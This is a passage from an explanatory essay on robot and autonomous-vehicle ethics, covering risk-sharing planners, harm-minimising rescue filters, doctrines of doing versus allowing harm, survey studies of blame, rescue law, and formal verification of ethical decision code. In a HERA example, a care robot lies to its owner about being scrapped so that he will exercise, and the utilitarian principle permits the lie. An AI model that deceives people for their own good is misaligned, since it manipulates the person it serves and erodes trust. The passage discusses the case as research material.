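Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three versions of their planner. An egoistic version minimised the risk from the car's perspective, an altruistic version minimised it from everyone else's, and a collective version minimised the average of the two. They ran all three in 683 scenarios, mostly at T-junctions. In one scenario, the car had to turn left across traffic. The egoistic version turned before another vehicle reached the junction, while the other two waited for it to pass.

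Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one exposed its own car to about 7 to 9 per cent more risk and reduced the risk to every other road user by 8 to 22 per cent. The altruistic version had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on its own car. The collective version merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict the car well, so it didn't always drive more cautiously. When they couldn't, it slowed down and took a wider gap further back.

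These are the planner's estimates of risk, not counts of crashes, and the other vehicles again did not react to the car. The researchers also had to set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were, because good models of this hardly exist yet. A real car would have to estimate what each driver had noticed, but Cruise's robotaxi could not even determine that a person was underneath it.

### Asking the public

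Somebody still has to choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues think they should come from a "social consensus" and propose studying what road users prefer. The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash and asked which one a driverless car should choose. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the results in *Nature* in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions from around the world.

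On average, people preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The German rules match the first preference, may allow acting on the second, and forbid acting on the third. Preferences also differed between countries. For instance, the preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Indonesia.

The survey is good evidence of what its visitors preferred, although they were volunteers, not a representative sample. But a car should not necessarily do what most of them chose. Visitors also tended to save people of higher social status, and hardly anyone would defend a law requiring cars to do that. A majority can prefer something unfair, particularly when it would hurt a minority.

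People also want different things from a car depending on whether they are inside it. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research which found that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, and point out that this encourages manufacturers to shift risk onto everybody else. A regulator could use a survey to find out whether passengers would accept 8 per cent more risk to make the roads safer for other people. If most refused, the regulator would still have to decide whether cyclists and pedestrians should bear that risk instead.

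## May a robot harm someone to prevent a worse harm?

In the hole example, the robot bumps into a woman to keep her from falling. She suffers a harm of 4 and avoids a harm of 10. Now suppose a man, Tom, is standing between them. The robot can reach the woman in time only by knocking him over, and it can then stop her without touching her. In this case, Tom suffers the harm of 4 and the woman avoids the harm of 10.

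The filter that Dennis and colleagues built adds up the harm to everybody, so it produces the same result in both cases, with a total of 4 if the robot acts and 10 if it doesn't. The written rule of 2014 is even cruder, because it refers to only one human and would leave out Tom's injury. But Tom gets nothing in return for his injury, so the robot's action is much harder to justify to him than to the woman.

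### Hurting a person for her own sake

The bump is easy to defend to the woman because she ends up better off. If she had noticed the hole, she would presumably have chosen the bruise herself. Surgeons rely on similar reasoning when they operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that this reasoning covers only the prevention of harm. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to pull him out of danger, but not to give him a benefit he can do without, such as a better memory. The 2014 robot stays within this limit because it scores only harms. It might exceed the limit if a designer counted missing a bus as a harm.

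In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discussed a case very like the hole. A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought others should warn the man and then leave him alone, since only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk.

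The robot's position usually resembles the risky bridge, because it can rarely predict with certainty that somebody will fall. By Mill's standard, it should call out first whenever there is time. The least-unsafe-outcome rule would select a warning without any special instruction, provided that "call out" is on the list of actions and the simulator predicts that the person will stop, because a successful warning scores 0 and bumping into her scores 4. If she hears the warning and keeps walking, though, the rule again selects bumping into her, whereas Mill would have the robot do nothing more.

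### When she knows the danger or refuses help

If the woman has seen the hole and is about to step round it, the robot's prediction that she will get hurt is wrong. If she is climbing into the hole to fetch her dog, the prediction may be accurate, but she has decided that the dog is worth the risk. More accurate harm scores won't help in that case, because the question is whether the decision is hers to make.

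Doctors often face this question. In many countries, a competent adult may refuse treatment even if she will die without it, and a doctor who treats her anyway commits an assault. The robot's harm-scoring rule does not account for refusal. A patient who refuses an injection has the same harm scores as one who consents, except for any distress the designer included.

People seem to be stricter with machines than with other people on this point. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, a paper on how robots' appearance affects moral judgments, earlier research found that people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, even when the circumstances and results are identical. But they accepted both human and robot nurses disobeying orders that might violate a patient's autonomy. So they objected to a robot overriding the patient, not to a robot using its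 own judgment.

Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, describes a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home and must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. One morning the patient is in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller, but the connection is down. Scheutz assumes that the drug is harmless and that the robot knows this. Under the least-unsafe-outcome rule, the robot would hand it over immediately. Scheutz thinks a human carer's choice would depend on how bad the pain was, how much empathy the carer had, and whether the carer could justify breaking the rule afterwards.

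The patient consents to the painkiller and it is in her interests, so the example is a strong case for breaking the rule. Part of its strength comes from assuming that the robot is right about the drug. In practice, the supervisor is there because the robot might be wrong, and the patient's consent doesn't help much if the robot has misidentified the pill.

A designer could have the robot check for refusals before it compares harms. If a competent adult has refused an action, the robot removes that action from its options, whatever its score. This is fairly easy in a home, where the robot knows the person and can ask her in advance. On the street, it may have two seconds and no way to tell whether the person is drunk, confused or a child. If she hasn't answered, it seems sensible to start from Mill's assumption that people don't want to fall into rivers.

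### Hurting Tom to help someone else

None of this justifies knocking Tom over. He isn't in danger, and he might well refuse if the robot had time to ask. Some philosophers think his case also differs in a more basic way, because the robot would be knocking him over, whereas it would only be allowing the woman to fall.

Philippa Foot argued in "The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect" (1967) that negative duties, such as not injuring others, are generally stronger than positive duties, such as bringing them aid. This explains why a doctor facing Taurek's choice may give the drug to the five, but may not kill one healthy person to use his organs for five others. The drug case involves only conflicting duties to give aid, while taking the organs would violate the duty not to kill.

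Foot also introduced the driver of a runaway tram, who can stay on a track where five people are working or steer onto a track with one. She thought he should steer towards the one, because he will kill someone either way and so should kill as few people as possible.

Judith Jarvis Thomson complicated this in "The Trolley Problem" (1985) by replacing the driver with a bystander next to a switch. The bystander can either let five people die or turn the trolley and kill one. By Foot's principle he should leave the switch alone, yet most people think he may turn the trolley. Thomson thought so too until "Turning the Trolley" (2008), where she argued that a bystander who would not turn the trolley onto himself cannot decently turn it onto a stranger.

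Unlike a person, a robot can often take the harm itself without anyone needing to regard this as heroic. If it could save the woman by driving into the hole, it should do that rather than touch Tom. Dennis and colleagues' filter would select that option.

Warren Quinn gave the distinction a different basis in 1989. In one of his examples, rescuers can save either five people drowning in one place or one person drowning in another, and they may save the five. In another, they can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road. Quinn thought they must not, because the man's body is his own and he has the main say over what others do to it. If other people could kill him whenever that led to a better overall outcome, his body would in effect be a common resource.

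In Quinn's third example, the rescuers are on a train that drives itself, and a man is trapped on the track ahead. They could brake, but they let the train run so they can reach the five in time. They take no action, but Quinn counts this as doing harm, because they want the train to go forward and it kills the man. By the same reasoning, a delivery robot that keeps rolling and hits someone has done harm rather than merely allowed it, so continuing on course isn't a morally neutral default for a moving machine.

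Neither Foot nor Quinn is committed to saying that the robot must never bruise Tom. If negative duties are stronger but not absolute, a bruise to Tom is probably acceptable when it saves a life. But under the filter, the robot would knock him over even if his injury scored 9. A designer could give negative duties more weight by multiplying any harm the robot does to a bystander by, say, 2. Knocking Tom over would then count as 8 if it bruised him, and the robot would do it, but it would count as 12 if his injury scored 6, and the robot would leave him alone. Harm that the robot does to the woman for her own sake would keep its ordinary score. To apply this rule, the robot would have to record who bears each harm and who benefits.

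### Tom as an obstacle and Tom as a tool

The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, permits some harms as side effects of a good action but forbids the same harms as a means to a good end.

Suppose the robot clips Tom's leg as it hurries past. His injury contributes nothing to the rescue, so it is a side effect. Suppose instead that the robot is too light to stop the woman, so it shoves Tom into her path as a barrier. His harm score is 4 either way, but in the second case the robot uses him. Quinn described a case in between, harming someone to remove an obstacle. If the robot pushes Tom out of its way, it targets him, but the rescue would have gone just as well if he had not been there. Quinn thought it worse to benefit from a person's presence than to remove him as an obstacle.

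Foot doubted this doctrine, though she had made it famous. In one of her examples, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who can't be moved. His death would be a side effect and of no use to anyone, yet she thought it clear that the hospital mustn't make the gas. Her own distinction explains why, since making the gas would kill him, while not making it would only fail to help the five.

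### The consequentialist reply

A consequentialist will answer that a harm is equally bad for the person who suffers it however it comes about. James Rachels argued for this in 1975 with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones goes in to do the same to his own cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Smith killed his cousin and Jones let his die, yet Jones seems no better. Defenders of the distinction between killing and letting die reply that it may matter in other cases, even if it makes no difference between two men with such wicked motives.

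The reply is stronger when it concerns a robot's designer. A bystander who freezes next to a switch may not have decided anything, but a designer who programs the robot to stand still while the woman falls has thought about it and tested the code. Even if the robot only allows the fall, the designer has chosen a policy under which people fall, and cannot use panic or reluctance as an excuse. The earlier argument about agreeing to a rule in advance also favours the rescue, as long as each person is equally likely to be in Tom's position or the woman's.

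People often complain that consequentialism asks too much of them. The web page *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* notes that utilitarianism requires people to do the most good they can, whereas few people give away everything they don't need or donate a spare kidney to a stranger. This complaint doesn't apply to a robot, which has no organs to donate and no life of its own to lead. The burden falls on its owner and on people like Tom.

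Consequentialists have reasons of their own to protect Tom. If the robot is wrong about the woman, it hurts him for nothing. If people learn that delivery robots knock pedestrians over to protect others, they will avoid the robots or kick them. Both are reasons to give some extra weight to the harm a robot does to bystanders, so the two sides could agree on much of the robot's program. They would still disagree about cases in which the robot's prediction is certain and nobody will ever find out what it did, but engineers don't have to design for those cases.

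### Can other principles be programmed?

The 2014 robot doesn't consider consent, the difference between doing and allowing harm, or the difference between using Tom and passing him. This is what Rebecca Reilly-Cooper's remark about "one kind of moral consideration" means in practice. In the Robohub post that quotes her, Winfield gives an engineer's reason for considering only consequences. A simulator can estimate them, and he found it much harder to see how anyone would build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

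Prohibitions alone can't settle every choice a robot faces, as Scheutz shows. A designer begins with a list of forbidden actions. The robot may then do nothing when it ought to act, so the designer forbids doing nothing in those situations. Eventually the robot faces a situation in which every option is forbidden, and it needs a way to choose among them. It could choose the one with the highest utility, but Scheutz objects that some rights are supposed to hold whatever the utility. In his example, killing a person is never acceptable, so no calculation should be able to select it.

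Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, took a different route. HERA, which stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that tests one description of a situation against several moral principles. An engineer supplies the description, which contains:

- the actions available to the robot, including doing nothing
- the possible consequences, each of them either true or false
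- equations stating which actions and consequences bring about which others
- a whole number for how good or bad each action and consequence is
- what the robot intends by each action

The software counts one thing as a cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. It then checks each principle, written as a logical formula. The utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total value. The Pareto principle permits it unless some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Double effect permits it if five conditions hold: the action is not bad in itself, the robot intends nothing bad, it intends something good, nothing bad is a means to something good, and the good outweighs the bad.

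In one of the paper's examples, a care robot's owner, Mr Smith, won't exercise. The robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it can't motivate him. The lie causes a false belief, which motivates him to exercise, and the exercise makes him healthy. Lindner and colleagues give the false belief a value of −1, health +5 and ill health −5.

| Principle | Lying | Not lying | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
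| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Lying totals −1 + 5 = 4, while not lying leaves him unhealthy |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Each option is better in one respect and worse in another |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Not applicable | The false belief is a means to his health |

Lying meets four of the five conditions of double effect. It fails the fifth because Mr Smith gets healthy only by believing something false. The text elsewhere calls not lying permissible, but the principle doesn't apply to it, because doing nothing never directly causes anything in these models. In effect, the distinction between doing and allowing is already part of the models.

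The paper's version of the trolley switch passes all three principles, because the single worker's death does nothing to save the five. In another example, a boat is sinking under the weight of four people, and the crew can save three by throwing the heaviest man overboard. Surprisingly, double effect permits this too. He would have drowned with the others anyway, so by the software's test, throwing him overboard doesn't cause his death. The model also doesn't represent when events happen, so by the same test, a robot that killed a dying patient would not have caused her death.

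What double effect permits depends heavily on how the engineer describes the situation. Take the original hole example, with a collision worth −4 and avoiding the fall worth +10. If the engineer writes that the collision stops the woman, something bad is a means to something good, and the principle forbids the rescue. If the engineer describes the same event as harmless contact that both stops her and happens to bruise her, the bruise is a side effect and the principle permits the rescue. Foot raised this problem with her example of a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave, whose companions will drown unless they blow him out with dynamite. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to claim that they meant only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect.

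Like the filter, HERA doesn't record whom each consequence affects, so it can't distinguish a lie that harms Mr Smith for his own good from one that harms him for his neighbour's good. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that applying some principles requires knowing whether a person who is harmed also gets something that compensates for it, which is the difference between the woman and Tom.

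Designers don't have to set all the values by hand. In one toy example, a robot doesn't know whether people value cakes or deaths, so it starts by giving equal probability to the four possible combinations. After it observes one person praising a cake and another condemning a death, its confidence that baking a cake is permissible on the utilitarian principle rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A robot might learn in the same way how much people mind when it blocks their path, but it would have to inconvenience a fair number of them first.

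Lindner and colleagues built HERA into a talking robot called IMMANUEL, which discusses dilemmas and explains its verdicts by saying which condition an action fails to meet. They suggest that a robot could hesitate or ask a person when its principles conflict. This would work for the care robot, since Mr Smith's exercise can wait until tomorrow, but a robot beside the hole has no time to ask.

### What people expect of robots

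*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare how people judge humans and robots in such a dilemma. It reports two online experiments with 316 people in total. In the story, four miners are in a runaway train that is about to hit a wall. A repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" can divert the train onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Each participant read about either the repairman or the robot, learned whether he or it diverted the train, and judged whether that decision was wrong and how much blame the repairman or robot deserved on a scale from 0 to 100.

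According to *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* by Scheutz and Malle, 49 per cent of participants in the second experiment called it morally wrong when the human diverted the train, and 15 per cent when he left it alone. The order was reversed for the robot, with 13 per cent thinking it wrong to divert the train and 30 per cent thinking it wrong not to. So people seemed to want the robot to sacrifice the one miner.

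Later studies make this finding look weaker. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, added drawings to the story and ran three more experiments with about 2,000 people in total. In the first, participants blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for leaving the train alone than for diverting it, but they judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a human. The pattern also disappeared when the text emphasised the single miner. The second and largest experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce the effect. The third did, though the result for the pictured robot fell just short of statistical significance.

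Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, compared responses in Japan and the United States. They first gave the original story to 503 people in Japan. In a second experiment, they gave 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States a version in which the repairman or robot can open a chute, which kills one miner and stops the train. The second experiment's totals exclude the 19 per cent of Japanese participants and 25 per cent of Americans who were given the robot story but refused to treat the robot as a moral agent.

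The average blame scores from these experiments were:

| Experiment | Human acts | Human stands by | Robot acts | Robot stands by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, second experiment | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment, mechanical robot | 48 | 28 | 24 | 31 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third experiment, mechanical robot with picture | 50 | 32 | 34 | 39 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan, original story | 38 | 22 | 36 | 30 |
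| Komatsu and colleagues, both countries, chute story | 41 | 14 | 42 | 24 |

In every row, the robot got more blame than the human for standing by. The gap was often small, and in the chute story it was not statistically significant for the Americans alone. But in three of the five rows, people blamed the robot more for acting than for standing by, so a company that wanted only to avoid blame might still prefer a robot that did nothing.

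Scheutz and Malle also tested whether it matters if the miner is used as a means to save the others. In their version, the train slows down because it hits him. Among 199 participants, 36 per cent thought it wrong to divert the train and 16 per cent thought it wrong not to. These judgements did not differ between human and robot. This fits the doctrine of double effect, since people no longer made an exception for the robot when it used someone as a means. But the new text also mentioned saving lives more often, which Scheutz and Malle say might explain some of the change.

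Other experiments don't fit the idea that people want robots to maximise the number of survivors. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, about a rescuer who has to save somebody. People judged a robot more favourably if it saved one innocent victim than if it saved two people who had caused the accident. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research using a similar story, in which people judged a human lifeguard no more harshly for one choice than for the other. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found across nine studies that people would rather machines made no moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, partly because machines lack a complete mind.

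Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several reveal little or nothing about utilitarian thinking. Someone who would divert the train doesn't necessarily care about everybody's welfare equally. The dilemmas also differ from the situation of the robot at the hole. Their outcomes are certain and involve several deaths, whereas the robot must act on an uncertain prediction and the likely injury is a bruise. None of the trolley experiments addressed whether a robot may hurt a person to protect that same person, which is the main case the 2014 rule was written for.

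### Rescue and necessity in law

English law and most American states impose no general duty to rescue a stranger. A passer-by may legally watch a man drown in a pond, unless the passer-by pushed him in or has some special responsibility for him, as a lifeguard does. Germany and France make it a crime not to help in an emergency when a person could do so without serious danger, but these laws apply to people at the scene. A robot is not a legal person, and its manufacturer is usually somewhere else, so even in Germany the maker of a parcel robot probably commits no offence by leaving out a rescue function.

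In common-law countries, someone who begins a rescue must generally take reasonable care, even if they had no duty to help in the first place. If other people hold back because the robot is on its way, and it then turns round as the 2014 robot did when there were two proxies, they have lost time they could have used to help. A company that advertises its robot as a lifeguard would take on still more responsibility.

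The defence of necessity deals with harm done during a rescue. In *Re F* (1989), a House of Lords case about medical treatment without consent, Lord Goff said that someone who drags another person out of the way of an oncoming vehicle commits no wrong. He added that necessity doesn't cover help given against the known wishes of a person capable of forming them, or help given when someone more suitable is ready to act. This is close to Mill's position, and a bump that saves the woman from the hole would fit it well.

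Section 34 of the German criminal code justifies harming one person's interests to protect another's only if the protected interest substantially outweighs the harmed one and the act is an appropriate way to protect it. Saving a life would probably justify bruising someone, but it would not justify killing someone else. English courts have also refused to accept necessity as a defence to murder since 1884, when two shipwrecked sailors were tried for killing and eating a cabin boy.

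A Minnesota case from 1910, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, suggests a way to be fairer to Tom. A ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a dock during a storm, and it battered the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage. On the same principle, a robot could be right to knock Tom over and its owner could still owe him compensation. But that case involved damage to property, and courts are less willing to let people buy the right to injure someone.

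All these defences are meant for someone who has to act in an emergency. The manufacturer chose how the robot would behave while in an office, perhaps years earlier, and could have chosen differently. If Tom sued, the dispute would more likely be about whether the robot was a defective product. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. A court would therefore have to decide whether a pedestrian is entitled to expect that a parcel robot won't knock him over to save somebody else. If the robot had stood still, the woman would have found it much harder to persuade a court that she was entitled to expect it to rescue her. For now, the law gives manufacturers more reason to omit the rescue than to include it.

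## Can it be proved that a robot follows the rule?

The e-puck rescued a single proxy human in every run, but no set of runs can cover every position, speed and starting time. A model checker is a program that explores every state another program can reach and checks whether a stated property holds in all of them. If the property fails in any state, the checker returns the steps that led to the failure.

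Checking the rule is difficult because there are so many states. Suppose a robot has three possible moves per turn and a person has two. After one turn there are 6 possible histories, and after ten turns there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. Many of these histories lead to the same state, so the checker saves time by skipping states it has already examined. But it can finish only if the number of states is finite, and a robot in a real arena can be in infinitely many positions.

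### The hole on a five-by-five grid

Dennis and colleagues got round this by rebuilding the hole scenario on a grid of 25 squares. Their model checker, AJPF, works on Java programs, so they rewrote the decision-making in Java as the filter that minimises harm to people first and harm to the robot second. The hole was in the middle square, and the robot and two simulated people started in a column along one side. At each time step, the robot could drive in a straight line to any square, and each person had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

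AJPF confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that nobody ever fell, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and a person, so the robot would have fallen in before reaching her. The team therefore checked the narrower property that a person never falls if the robot believes that she is in danger and that it has a safe path to her. AJPF confirmed this for both people.

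That result is a little surprising, because if both people stepped towards the hole at once and the robot could reach either, it would have to abandon one of them, and the property would fail for that person. This never happened because whenever both were in danger, the hole was between the robot and person 2, so the robot had no safe path to her. The robot was in that position because neither person was in danger until she had taken a step, so it used its first move to head for its goal and always went to the same far corner.

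The team then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Person 1 never fell, but person 2 fell with a probability of 0.71875, or 23 times in 32. At least one person therefore always survived on the grid, whereas the physical e-puck robot saved neither proxy in 14 of its 33 runs. Dennis and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot could cross the whole arena in one step. The simulated people also moved at random instead of heading steadily for the hole. The probability therefore does not estimate how often a real robot would fail.

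The property they proved is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires nothing of a robot that has no safe path to anyone. A robot that drove into a corner at the start and stayed out of reach would satisfy it. Something like this happened with person 2, because the robot's own move put her out of reach. The team acknowledges that the filter checks one action at a time and can't detect that a harmless move now may leave only harmful ones later. To prevent this, a designer would have to check a stronger property, such as that the robot never moves out of reach of a person when it could make progress without doing so.

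### Checking the filter by itself

To get a result that did not depend on the grid, Dennis and colleagues removed the grid altogether. They gave the filter four unnamed actions and attached predicted outcomes to each one. There were four possible outcomes: the person falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the person is in a collision, and the robot is in a collision. Any combination could occur, so each action had 2⁴ = 16 possible predictions, and the four actions together had 16⁴ = 65,536. AJPF explored them all and confirmed two properties:

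- If the filter selects an action that drops the person into the hole, every other action drops her into it too.
- If the filter selects an action that drops the robot into the hole, every other action either does the same or harms the person.

A robot that uses this filter will not let a person fall if it has predicted that one of its available actions would prevent the fall. This holds even when the combination of predictions is unusual or another action would get the robot to its goal faster.

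Everything else depends on the predictor. The proof doesn't show that the robot has the right location for the hole, can tell where the person is going, or has a useful rescue on its list of actions. If the simulator places the hole a metre to the left of its real position, the proof will still be valid, but the filter may apply the rule correctly and select an action that lets the person fall.

The proof has a gap even if the predictions are perfect, because it allowed at most one collision with a person per action. The filter treats three collisions as worse than one fatal fall, so if the team had allowed three, AJPF would have found a case in which the filter lets somebody fall to avoid them. The proof also applies only to the Java filter. Nobody proved anything about the Python program, which used potential functions, that the e-pucks ran in 2014.

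### An aircraft with only bad options

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had already proved something similar about a program for unmanned aircraft. The program normally follows ready-made plans that comply with the rules of the air, and the team assumes these are ethical. If no plan applies or a plan has failed, the program requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each with the ethical principles it might break.

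Every principle has a rank, and a higher rank means that breaking it is worse. The program prefers the plan whose worst violation has the lowest rank. If two plans tie, it compares how many violations they have at that rank, then moves down to the next rank. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land:

| Landing site | Principles at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
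| Field with people in it | Do not collide with people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with power lines | Do not damage critical infrastructure (4), do not collide with objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), do not damage own aircraft (1) |
| Empty public road | Do not damage critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The program rejects the field with people because landing there breaks a principle of rank 5. Landing at either of the other two sites breaks a principle of rank 4, but landing near the power lines also breaks one of rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

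Since the program never adds ranks together, no amount of property damage can outweigh a collision with a person. This avoids the filter's problem with three bumps and a fall. But the program checks only whether a plan might break a principle, not how likely or serious the violation would be. It treats a field with one walker in a far corner the same as a crowded one, so the aircraft would risk cutting a town's electricity to avoid a tiny chance of hitting the walker.

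The team ran the model checker, AJPF, on a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and doesn't give way. The unmanned aircraft turns right, as the rules require. If that fails, it can turn left, make an emergency landing or return to base. AJPF let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point, so it covered every order in which the plans might fail. It confirmed that the program broke a principle only when every untried plan would have broken one at least as serious.

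Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and explored only 54 states. The planner was a stand-in that returned a fixed list of options, and the team called the work preliminary. A later journal paper, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), states the condition that applies to all these results, which is that the program chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

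### Checking a program that ran on a robot

The grid study showed that it's hard to extract an accurate model of ethical code mixed into a larger Python program. Bremner and colleagues therefore wrote their NAO robot's decision module in a more restricted style. The module stores statements about the situation, called beliefs, and acts on them through explicit rules. A tool then automatically translated the module into a form that AJPF could check.

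The module compares tasks in pairs on the person's safety, then on how well the robot carries out an order, then on the robot's own safety. On each measure, either task may be better, or neither. AJPF supplied every combination of these results and confirmed three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws:

- If the robot chooses a task, no other task is better for the person's safety.
- If another task would carry out the order better, that task is worse for the person's safety.
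- If another task would be safer for the robot, that task is worse for the person's safety or for the order.

With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and each check took less than a minute. With three tasks, the team gave up after a week.

These properties apply only when the robot chooses a task, so a robot that never chose one would pass all three checks. Bremner and colleagues therefore tried to prove that the robot always chooses a task, but AJPF quickly found a counterexample. It supplied every combination of results, including circular ones in which every task lost to another, and in those cases the module selected nothing.

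The team then restricted the inputs to comparisons that are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Without circular comparisons, AJPF could prove that the robot always chooses a task. The restriction also made the three-task model small enough for AJPF to finish checking. The model had 1,708,076 states, and checking each of the three laws took between 64 and 76 hours.

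AJPF did not check whether the real robot's comparisons are transitive. The team argued separately that they are, using informal proofs that rely on basic assumptions about how objects behave in space. They also suggest running a monitor on the robot to detect when an assumption behind the proof no longer holds, because from then on the robot operates in an "unverified" state.

In the rescue experiments, the robot compared five tasks, two from its controller and three from its planner, so checking only three may not seem enough. The team says that three are sufficient because the planner adds three, but that count leaves out the controller's two. Checking all five by brute force would be infeasible. Five tasks make ten pairs, and with three measures and three possible results for each, a pair has 27 combinations, which gives 27¹⁰, or about 200 trillion, before the restriction removes any.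 However, the module selects a task only if it beats every other task in a direct comparison, so the three laws should hold for any number of tasks, and a short argument on paper is enough to show it. The model checker is useful mainly for finding mistakes in the code.

AJPF can't find every error, because it took the result of each comparison as an input and never checked whether the program correctly works out which of two distances is safer. A program that copied the paper's reversed inequalities would pass every check while preferring tasks that leave people closer to danger.

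AJPF also checked a translation of the Python code instead of the code itself, which the team acknowledges as a weakness. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a design that avoids this. The robot's high-level decisions are written in Gwendolen, a language that AJPF can check directly, so the checker examines the same code that the robot will run. The check is done beforehand, so it doesn't slow the robot down. The design follows a recommendation in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) to leave such decisions to a component made of explicit symbolic rules so that engineers can verify them.

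The 2026 design still depends on what the robot believes. One of its example properties is that the robot will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". A robot with a faulty positioning system could believe this while standing somewhere else.

### When the rule itself is wrong

A program can follow its rule perfectly and still do something absurd. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) gives the example of a smart home that controls the lights and can start an evacuation. Its program follows the doctrine of double effect. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

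The designers expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone if a fire broke out in the dark, but it did not evacuate anyone. The program ruled out using a bad means to a good end. The lights counted as a bad means because they used electricity and people needed them to find their way out. Dennis and Fisher think many people asked to approve the model would have missed the problem. The designers could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect and allow the evacuation.

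A mistake in the ranking can be just as bad. In another of the aircraft scenarios, the brakes fail on a runway, and the aircraft can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue straight towards a manned aircraft. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as worst, but the printed code reverses the order, so under the paper's own definition the aircraft would continue straight. The paper reports that it turned left, so this is probably an error in the listing. But a model checker given the printed code would confirm that the aircraft obeyed its ranking.

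Dennis and Fisher recommend also checking scenarios in which people agree on the right answer. For the house, the property to check would be that it always evacuates in a fire, day or night. For the aircraft low on fuel, they checked every combination of available landing sites and confirmed that it would land on a public road only when no empty field was available.

The same method would show how the filter affects bystanders. If a designer used AJPF to check that the robot never knocks one person over to save another, it would return Tom's case as a counterexample. The designer would then have to change either the rule or the requirement. This works only for scenarios that somebody has thought of, but it's much better than discovering the problem after a robot has knocked someone over.

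Some robots may learn their users' values and change their rules accordingly. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a robot could recheck itself against standard scenarios and report any conflict. This requires the robot to store what it learns as explicit rules. They say that if a robot's ethical behaviour comes entirely from patterns learned from data, formal proof may be beyond current methods, and engineers would have to rely on testing.

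### The ethical black box

Since no proof covers the robot's predictions, an investigator needs a record of them. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store its sensor data and relevant internal states. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), which uses the humanoid robot Pepper as an example, adds motor commands, joint positions and high-level decisions to the data recorded.

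*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard. The recorder can be a separate device or software, and it is meant to help people investigate near misses as well as accidents. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), the researchers had by then built and tested several recorders, including one for the e-puck robot.

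The data recorder in the 2019 NAO experiments also served as an ethical black box. At each update, it stored time-stamped records of the module's beliefs, the rule the module applied and the result of every comparison. In one rescue, the records showed that either of two meeting points would keep the proxy human far enough from danger, and that the robot chose the one safer for itself.

Records like these let an investigator tell a bad prediction from a bad choice. Suppose a person falls into a hole beside a robot. If the robot had predicted that she would turn away, the fault is in its model of people. If it had predicted the fall and could have rescued her but chose another action, the fault is in the decision code or in the assumptions behind its proof.

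Bremner and colleagues argue that outsiders need access to this information, even though companies worry about liability. They complain that makers of partly autonomous vehicles have let only their own experts examine the recorders. After the San Francisco collision, the public got to see Exponent's analysis because Cruise chose to release a redacted version.

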